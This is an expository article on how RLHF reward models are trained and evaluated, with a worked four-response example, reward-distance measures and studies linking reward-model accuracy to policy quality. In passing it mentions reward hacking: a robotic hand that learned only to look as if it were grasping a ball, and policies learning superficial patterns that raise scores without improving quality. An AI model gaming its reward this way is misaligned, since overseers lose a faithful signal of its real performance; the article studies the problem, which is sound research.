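# What a reward model should learn about human preferences: predicting ratings or capturing the distinctions that decide actions

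## What does a reward model learn, and how are its scores used?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score representing how much people would approve of the response. Developers of language models train it on human judgments, and increasingly on judgments by other AI systems. They then use the scores to choose among a language model's responses or to train the language model. The system guided by the scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

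A developer may want a reward model to predict people's ratings as accurately as possible, or to represent the differences between responses that change which one the policy gives. Often the same model does both. The cases where it doesn't are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

### From comparisons to scores

Cheaper substitutes for human judgment track it poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. ROUGE, the usual automatic metric for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, and earlier work had criticised it for correlating weakly with readers' judgments. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong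 synonym.

People can tell those errors apart, but they are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs scores for many responses that nobody has read. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reinforcement learning stage that used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A reward model trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts supplied every score.

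Labellers mostly compare responses rather than grade them. In the summarisation project, they picked the better of two summaries of a post, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team did so 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure mostly captures the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

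To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, a logistic function of the difference between their scores r:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the two scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

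Training starts from a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. For each comparison in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

Reducing this loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The push on each score is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred, so it weakens as the gap between the scores grows. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.95 gets a tenth of the push that a pair at 0.5 gets.

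The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of their reference summaries to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. It calls the result a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device", and says the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, though it does not capture every reason why preferences vary.

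### Two senses of predicting well

Predictive fit is how well a reward model predicts judgments that were not in its training data. It has two common measures, which can give conflicting results.

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Some tests use larger sets of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at the Allen Institute for AI, mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25% rather than 50%. On held-out human comparisons, accuracy typically peaks at 60 to 75%, according to *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023). Labellers often disagree with one another, so some of the remaining error probably comes from the data rather than the models.

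Log loss is the training loss above, computed on held-out judgments. Unlike ranking accuracy, it depends on the size of the gap between scores. Suppose 73% of people prefer one response to another, and three reward models all score that response higher, by 0.1, 1 and 4. All three models have 73% accuracy on individual judgments, but their average log losses are 0.67, 0.58 and 1.10. Giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred would produce a log loss of 0.69. The model with the largest gap does worse than that because log loss heavily penalizes its confident prediction whenever a labeller disagrees with the majority. The claim that a reward model predicts ratings well is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

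### Three uses of the scores

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model's scores, and it does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Policy gradient training changes the policy. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of each in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average; responses below the average become less likely. Most developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy π₀, so that training seeks the policy π that maximises

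$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score. The KL divergence in the second is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become, and β sets the price. A response that has become twice as likely costs β × log 2, or about 0.69β. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues add it against overoptimisation, which means pushing the learned reward up until the quality it is supposed to track stops rising or falls.

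KL divergence also gives a rough measure of how strongly best-of-N optimizes against a reward model. It is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four samples and only 5.9 for a thousand.

Developers also use scores to filter data. They keep the high-scoring responses and fine-tune a model on them as if they were human demonstrations. One corpus in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has about 26,000 responses, each the highest-scoring of six samples. Those scores came from written criteria, but a learned reward model can also provide such scores. This is in effect best-of-N with the selection done before training, and any error in the scores affects which responses the model is trained on.

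These uses differ in which responses the reward model scores. Responses that the current policy generates are on-policy, and responses from other models or from people are off-policy. In policy gradient training, the reward model scores only on-policy responses, which change as training proceeds. But the responses used to train and test it are often off-policy. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between responses from earlier, supervised versions of the model, and the responses in the benchmark RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and some human writers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on off-policy benchmarks can mislead when the policy's own responses are substantially different.

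### What stands in for the true reward

The true reward is the quality the reward model is supposed to track. Nobody can observe it directly, and measuring it with new human judgments at every stage of an experiment is too expensive. Most experiments therefore use a stronger reward model in place of the true reward.

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. Since the gold model can easily score any response, they could compare the learned reward with the true reward at every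 step and see where the two diverged.

Such an experiment tests how a learned model departs from the source of its labels, but not whether those labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and recall a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in an earlier project, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also caution that reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and its smaller copy both fail to penalise confident falsehoods, for example, that shared error will count as a success. The gold model's labels were also consistent, because it always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, whereas human labellers disagreed on roughly one pair in four. Results from this design are best read as evidence about approximation error, and they probably understate other sources of error.

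### Learned reward models in 2026

Developers no longer rely on learned scores alone. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they use that check. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes combining three kinds of reward for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Fixed rules give precise rewards but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but policies can more easily learn superficial patterns that raise the score without improving quality. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit in this way, but their scores are noisier.

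DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has gone further by dropping conventional reward models with a single learned score, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Instead, the language model itself judges responses to hard-to-check tasks with the help of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. DeepSeek still uses a small set of human annotations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with an automatic check of correctness, developers must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. So developers still face the choice between fitting judgments and picking out what matters without conventional reward models, though the evidence on that choice comes mostly from those models.

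### An example with four responses

A small example makes the disagreement concrete. A prompt has four possible responses, and for once the true reward of each is known.

| Response | True reward | Probability under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 |

The starting policy earns 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48 on average. A, the best response, is also the rarest, and B, which is nearly as good, is the most common. The reward model learns only from people's comparisons of A, B, C and D, without access to the true rewards. Its scores will determine how far the policy's average reward rises from 0.48 toward 1.0.

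### The case for each aim

The argument for predicting ratings starts from the fact that they are a developer's only evidence of preference. Anyone who says that some predictable difference between responses doesn't matter must rely on either more ratings or their own opinion, which human feedback was meant to replace. If ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward inside it, a reward model that matches every choice probability has recovered every difference in true reward between A, B, C and D, which is all a policy could need to choose among them. The same reward model can also rank samples from one policy and later train another, and its developer can test it on held-out judgments without knowing which policy will use it. A reward model fitted to one policy's choices may not work for another, because a new policy chooses among different responses.

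Those who put decisions first reply that no actual reward model comes near this ideal, so it matters where its errors fall. Lambert and Calandra call the problem objective mismatch, a term from the branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. There, the most accurate model does not always lead to the best performance on the task. Average fit counts every pair of responses equally, even though some pairs matter more than others to which response is chosen. If a reward model wrongly ranks D above C, best-of-N loses nothing as long as A or B is among the samples and still scores highest. If it ranks D above A, best-of-N can lose a full point. Both errors lower ranking accuracy by the same amount if the two pairs are equally common in the test. On this view, a developer with limited data and a model of limited size would do better to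 use both to tell A from D, and accept worse predictions of how people rate two responses that the policy should not give anyway.

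## Which differences between reward models change what the policy does?

Two reward models can give every response a different score and still lead to the same policy. They can also agree on most comparisons and lead to policies of very different quality. Which differences affect the policy depends on the method that uses the scores, because each method discards part of the information in them.

### What each use of the scores ignores

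Best-of-N sampling discards the most information about the scores, because it uses only their order within a prompt. Adding 10 to every score, or doubling or cubing every score, doesn't change which response is selected.

Training with a KL penalty uses more of the information. The policy that maximises the expected score minus the penalty has a known formula, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use to analyse the effect of errors in the reward:

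$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π_r.

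Adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because each numerator and Z(x) grow by the same factor, e^(c/β). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores does change the policy, because training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, while a gap of 0.02 multiplies them by only 1.2, although both gaps rank the two responses in the same order.

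Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt also has no effect on policy gradient training without a penalty, because the algorithm subtracts the prompt's average score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number scales each update, much as changing the learning rate would. The updates again depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order, because the gaps determine which responses exceed the average and by how much.

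People's comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't reveal a constant added to all of that prompt's scores, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a suitable neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, if the true reward is smooth enough. The missing constant doesn't affect methods that also use only score differences within a prompt. It matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by fine-tuning on every response that scores above a single threshold. Prompts with high constants would then contribute mediocre responses, and prompts with low constants might contribute none.

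### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict the probabilities of people's choices, because a developer only wants to find the best response. They propose order consistency as the goal. For any two responses, the learned reward r̂ should agree with the true reward r about which is better:

$$\left(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\right)\left(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\right) > 0$$

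A learned reward that always ranks responses in the same order as the true reward is a strictly increasing function of it. The Bradley-Terry model is meant to get the preference probabilities right as well as the order, which may be harder. Sun and colleagues give the example of neural classifiers, which are often overconfident but widely used because they are accurate.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, with the log-odds serving as the score. They compared such classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models provided the labels in place of humans, with error rates between 5% and 38%, and each learned reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500. The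 classifiers generally picked better responses, and their performance dropped less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results support order consistency only for optimisers that need nothing more than a ranking. Sun and colleagues give two examples, sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, where an agent picks one action in each situation. An agent that can always pick the top-ranked response doesn't need to know the size of the gaps between rewards. The gaps matter under a KL penalty, which makes the policy spread its probability over several responses. Every run used best-of-N because training a separate policy for each of the 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute, so the experiments could not detect any harm from distorted gaps.

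The order-consistency theorem is also hard to apply to human data. Under the theorem, a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. But the required agreement is more than 85%, well above what reward models typically reach on human comparisons. Some pairs will therefore be in the wrong order, and order consistency is not a measure of which pairs matter most.

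### Five reward models for the same four responses

In the example with four responses, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the starting policy produces these responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose people's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with these true rewards, and β is 0.1.

If the reward model has learned the true rewards exactly, the formula multiplies each starting probability by e raised to ten times the reward. That gives 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 for A, 0.4 × e⁸ ≈ 1,192 for B, 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.2 for C and 0.2 for D. Dividing each by their sum, about 3,397, gives a policy that produces A 65% of the time, B 35%, and C or D less than 0.1%. Its average true reward is 0.65 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.93, up from 0.48 at the start.

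The table compares this reward model with four flawed ones. Excess log loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is the average log loss over the six pairs minus the loss the true rewards would give. The last two columns give the average true reward under the trained policy and under best-of-4 sampling.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs in the right order | Excess log loss | KL-penalised policy, β = 0.1 | Best of 4 |
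|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| A and B swapped | 0.8, 1.0, 0.2, 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.006 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| C and D swapped | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.006 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Compressed | 0.53, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| B demoted | 1.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The two swaps score the same on both measures of predictive fit. Each swap reverses one pair, which adds 0.020 to the loss, and makes the gap in four other pairs wrong by 0.2, which adds about 0.004 per pair. Averaged over six pairs, the excess is 0.006. But the swaps affect the policy very differently. Swapping A and B gives A a weight of 298 and B a weight of 8,811, so the policy produces B 97% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.81. Swapping C and D changes their weights to 0.3 and 1.5, which hardly affects the policy because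 the combined weight of A and B is in the thousands. Zhang and colleagues find the same asymmetry for a continuous range of rewards. In their formula for the policy's value, the weight on a response grows exponentially with its score, so mistakes among the highest-scoring responses reduce that value the most.

The compressed scores put every pair in the right order, yet their excess log loss is about eight times that of either swap. With only 0.04 between the top and bottom scores, training multiplies the odds of A against D by e^0.4, or about 1.5, and the policy earns 0.52. The developer can fix this without new labels by lowering β to 0.004, which has the same effect as multiplying the scores by 25. The weights become 2,203 for A, 59 for B, 3.7 for C and 0.2 for D, and the policy earns 0.99. That is more than the 0.93 from the true reward at β = 0.1, but the policy has also moved further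 from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 2.1 instead of 1.2.

Changing β can't fix the swap of A and B. A starts out a quarter as likely as B, and because B has the higher score, training can only lower A's probability relative to B's. The policy's average reward never exceeds 0.81, and it approaches 0.80, the reward of B alone, as β approaches zero. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, since best-of-16 averages 0.96 with the right order but 0.80 with A and B swapped. Log loss therefore penalises the fault that a developer can fix far more than the swap, which a developer can't fix.

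Developers usually set one β for all prompts, so lowering it works only if the reward model compresses scores by about the same amount on every prompt. If it compresses them on only some prompts, a β low enough for the prompts with compressed scores will push the policy much too hard on the others. A narrow spread of scores also makes policy gradient updates smaller, even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly.

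The last row of the table gives B a score of 0.1, below C, which is wrong, yet the trained policy produces A 99.8% of the time and earns 0.999. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain how such an error can help policy gradient training. They study a simplified policy with exact gradients and a single prompt. When responses have no features in common, the gradient for each response's logit (the number from which the policy computes its probability) is the response's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. With the true rewards, the initial gradient is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.48) = 0.128 for B and 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.48) = 0.052 for A. B gains faster because the policy already produces it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can hold up training in this way for an arbitrarily long time, so giving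 it a low score can speed up progress toward the best one. They also find that errors on responses that score below the starting average, like the swap of C and D, usually do no harm.

Demoting B has a different effect with a KL penalty. The policy no longer divides its probability between A and B, so it moves further from its starting point, to a KL divergence of 2.3. Lowering β with the true rewards would do much the same. Under best-of-4 sampling, the error does great harm. A appears among the four samples only 34% of the time, and when it is missing and both B and C are present, the reward model picks C over B. The average falls to 0.55, the worst result in the column, although the same reward model is the best of the five for another use.

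### From single responses to sequences of actions

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, taking an action and collecting a reward at each step. Designers often add bonuses to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping, but some bonuses have side effects. An agent rewarded for each step toward a goal, but not penalized for steps away from it, may collect more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

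Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. Over a whole sequence, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. For a language model that gives one response to a prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the sequence ends after one step. Shaping then adds a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot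 determine.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends this into a general method for checking whether data is sufficient for a given use. A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is a problem only if those reward functions lead to different results in use. When the goal is to find an optimal policy, a lot of ambiguity is acceptable, because any change to the reward that leaves the best actions best is harmless. Much less is acceptable when the policy chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, as in the KL-penalised formula. Such a policy is unaffected by shaping and by any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same, but it does change with the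 size of the gaps between the actions' values.

One of their results is that noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. If people choose A over B 55% of the time and A over D 73% of the time, those frequencies show that the gap in reward is larger between A and D. People who always chose the better response would choose A every time in both cases, so the data would show only that A is better than B and D. The gold model's labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments are also error-free, so they show only which response is better.

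A reward model can rank outcomes correctly and still lead an agent to choose wrongly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose getting B for certain is worth 0.8 and a coin flip between A and D is worth 0.5. A reward model that scores A at 1.0, B at 0.4 and D at 0 keeps the right order, but it values the coin flip at 0.5, which is more than B. Training a KL-penalised policy constantly involves choices like this, because the policy is a probability distribution over responses and training compares one distribution with another.

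These results assume unlimited data and labellers whose errors follow the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that the information about gaps depends heavily on the form of these errors. If the errors follow a different curve, such as the normal distribution in Thurstone's older model of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model can still get the order right but will distort the gaps. Large gaps are also hard to estimate, because 98.2% of people prefer the better response when the gap is 4 and 99.3% do when it is 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare responses of fairly similar quality. Errors in very large gaps probably matter little for the policy, which will almost never give the worse response anyway.

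A harmless error can also become harmful when the available choices change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has learned which of three states its user likes best but has the other two in the wrong order. It behaves perfectly until the best state is out of reach, and then it goes to the worst one. Swapping the scores of C and D carries the same risk. If another policy can produce only C and D, with equal probability at the start, training at β = 0.1 yields an average true reward of 0.18 with the correct scores and 0.02 with the swapped ones.

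### Distances that discount harmless differences

To compare reward models without training a policy for each, a researcher needs a measure that ignores differences with no effect on preferences between policies. The ordinary distance between two sets of scores is unsuitable because it can be large when one set is double the other, which changes no preference, and very small when tiny scores are negated, which reverses every preference.

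Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to measure the distance between two reward functions. It converts each function to a standard form that removes shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the standardised functions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. EPIC ignores changes in scale, shift and shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as those that preserve the policy. The researcher must choose a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition between states counts in the correlation.

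That choice matters in the four-response example, where the standard form subtracts the average score. If all four responses count equally, the swap of A and B, the swap of C and D, and the compressed scores are all at a distance of 0.17 from the true reward. If each response is weighted by its probability under the starting policy, the distance is 0.14 for the swap of A and B and 0.18 for the swap of C and D, so the harmless swap looks worse. But if the weights come from the policy trained on the true reward, the distance is 0.98 for the swap of A and B, 0.03 for the swap of C and D, and 0.07 for the compressed scores.

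Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. Their bound requires the coverage distribution to include everything that the optimal policies do, and it is tightest when the distribution resembles those policies' behaviour. Because finding those policies is often impractical, they recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions instead, which makes the bound loose. With equal weights in the four-response example, the bound is at least 7 for either swap, though no policy there can lose more than 1. The bound also applies only to policies that are optimal for their reward function, without a KL penalty. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks.

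EPIC also has difficulty with learned rewards because it is meant to work across environments, so it can evaluate them on transitions that never occur in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned reward functions are inaccurate on such transitions, which fall outside their training distribution. For a language model, sampling all possible strings equally would produce almost entirely gibberish that no labeller has ever compared.

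*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) instead ties the measure to a particular environment. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes shaping, along with changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, then divides by the size of what remains and measures the distance between the results. Regret here is the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward, as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance guarantees that no such switch has a large regret, and a large distance guarantees that some switch does. EPIC provides neither guarantee for regret measured this way. Any other measure that provides both must agree with STARC to within constant factors.

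Skalse and colleagues tested these measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates for larger problems are less precise. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order.

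Even an exact measure of worst-case regret does not distinguish the harmful swap from the other in the four-response example. Worst-case regret is 0.36 for each swap and 0.33 for the compressed scores. For the swap of C and D, one way to get 0.36 is to start with a policy that gives A 20% of the time and C 80% of the time, and move to a policy that always gives D. The true reward falls from 0.36 to 0, but the swapped scores rate both policies at 0.2. KL-penalised training from the original starting policy would never produce a policy that always gives D, because it raises A and B far above D. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures. A measure that separates the two swaps would have to include the starting policy and how strongly training optimises it, neither of which is part of the reward function.

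## Does a reward model that predicts ratings better produce a better policy?

In the four-response example, two reward models with the same ranking accuracy and log loss led to policies worth 0.93 and 0.81. To find out how common such cases are, researchers train reward models of varying accuracy, optimise a policy against each, and compare the policies. In these experiments, accuracy usually separates bad reward models from decent ones. Among decent ones, it predicts best-of-N results fairly well but the results of policy training poorly.

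### The first experiments

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models, all versions of Longformer, a small language model for long texts, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by changing the number of training steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

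Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They also suggest that the reward models that produced better policies gave more useful scores, but the pattern differs by task. Compared with the most accurate model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher and less variable scores for factuality, and lower but more variable scores for completeness. The evaluation was also weak, because the three other reward models used to score the policies had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, barely above the best models being tested. With errors on more than a fifth of examples, they can easily misrank similar policies. The experiment is a reason to doubt that more accuracy always helps, but it is not good evidence that moderate accuracy is best.

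In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies up to a point, after which further gains in accuracy made no difference. They made ten reward models and ten starting policies from LLaMa2-7B by varying the amount of training data. They then trained each policy with each reward model to answer questions from StackExchange, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

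On the prompts used for reinforcement learning, the reward models still did well at comparing answers from the dataset but much worse on the policies' own answers. Annotators compared answers from two of the policies to 1,000 prompts, and the best reward model disagreed with them on 35% to 40% of the pairs (the paper gives both figures). Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, which was about 27% among the InstructGPT labellers. But when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts that caused the disagreements and trained again, the policy improved.

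### Which accuracy tests predict best?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship more systematically. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each, and optimised a Llama 3 8B policy against every one. They did this with best-of-N and again with PPO, without a KL penalty. Each reward model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine played the part of learned rewards, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy had achieved:

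$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average true reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. The other two policies come from optimising the learned reward and the true reward with identical settings. A value of 1 means that both of these policies have the same average true reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this value was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh, but policies trained on equally accurate reward models did differ considerably. They also ranked the policies and scored the one from the most accurate reward model 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine at random would average 0.31, so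 choosing by accuracy is better than chance but often misses the best policy.

Wen and colleagues then varied the test. Using the policy's own responses, as Lu and colleagues' result suggests, didn't reliably help. It lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65, a rise within the margin of error. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises harder, so the policy soon gives mostly high-ranking responses, and the reward model has to tell those apart. For the same reason, swapping A and B in the four-response example did more damage than swapping C and D.

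The choice of prompts also matters. With best-of-N, the reward model's accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results on maths, while the correlation for accuracy on other kinds of prompt never exceeded 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for maths prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to the others. The correlation for PPO also kept falling as GPT-4o paraphrased more of the test prompts. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, but when the number of human comparisons was fixed, it helped only with best-of-N.

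Expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, had a correlation with the policy's results of only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. More accurate probabilities therefore did little for these policies. This is less surprising given that best-of-N ignores the size of score gaps, and that rescaling the scores in PPO without a KL penalty is much like changing the learning rate. Calibration could matter more with a KL penalty, which this experiment did not use.

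Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances σ_r² and σ². When a policy seeks out high learned scores, a fraction d of the apparent gain is then real, and d depends only on accuracy:

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

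At 75% accuracy, half the gain is real, and at 90%, about 90% of it is. Since d can't be negative, optimising harder might raise the true reward less than it seems to, but would never lower it.

The results of Wen and colleagues don't fit this explanation. They used one reward model as the true reward and tracked its score as best-of-N drew more samples. The score hardly fell when that model was trained on clean labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every learned reward when 15% of the model's training labels were flipped. This kind of noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have been systematic. Ordinary reward models also differ in their training data and base models, which probably adds more systematic errors than random label flips do.

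### RewardBench 2: ranking 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in both uses. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models with a wide range of scores. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is an open model from the Allen Institute trained with supervised fine-tuning but not on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which included maths, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The researchers then graded the response that each reward model scored highest for each prompt.

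The correlation between benchmark scores and these grades was 0.87. The factuality section of the benchmark was the best single predictor, and the maths section predicted results in both maths and coding well. A developer who wants a reward model for best-of-N can therefore learn a lot from the benchmark.

The correlation is probably lower for a developer with a strong policy and a shortlist of good reward models. Comparing reward models with a wide range of scores makes a high correlation more likely, because the worst ones do badly on everything. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies gave so many correct responses that choosing among 16 of them made less difference, and a reward model's results on one test no longer matched its results on another.

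### RewardBench 2: training 17 policies

The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model each time and using a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They measured average scores on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. For comparison, a version of Tulu trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

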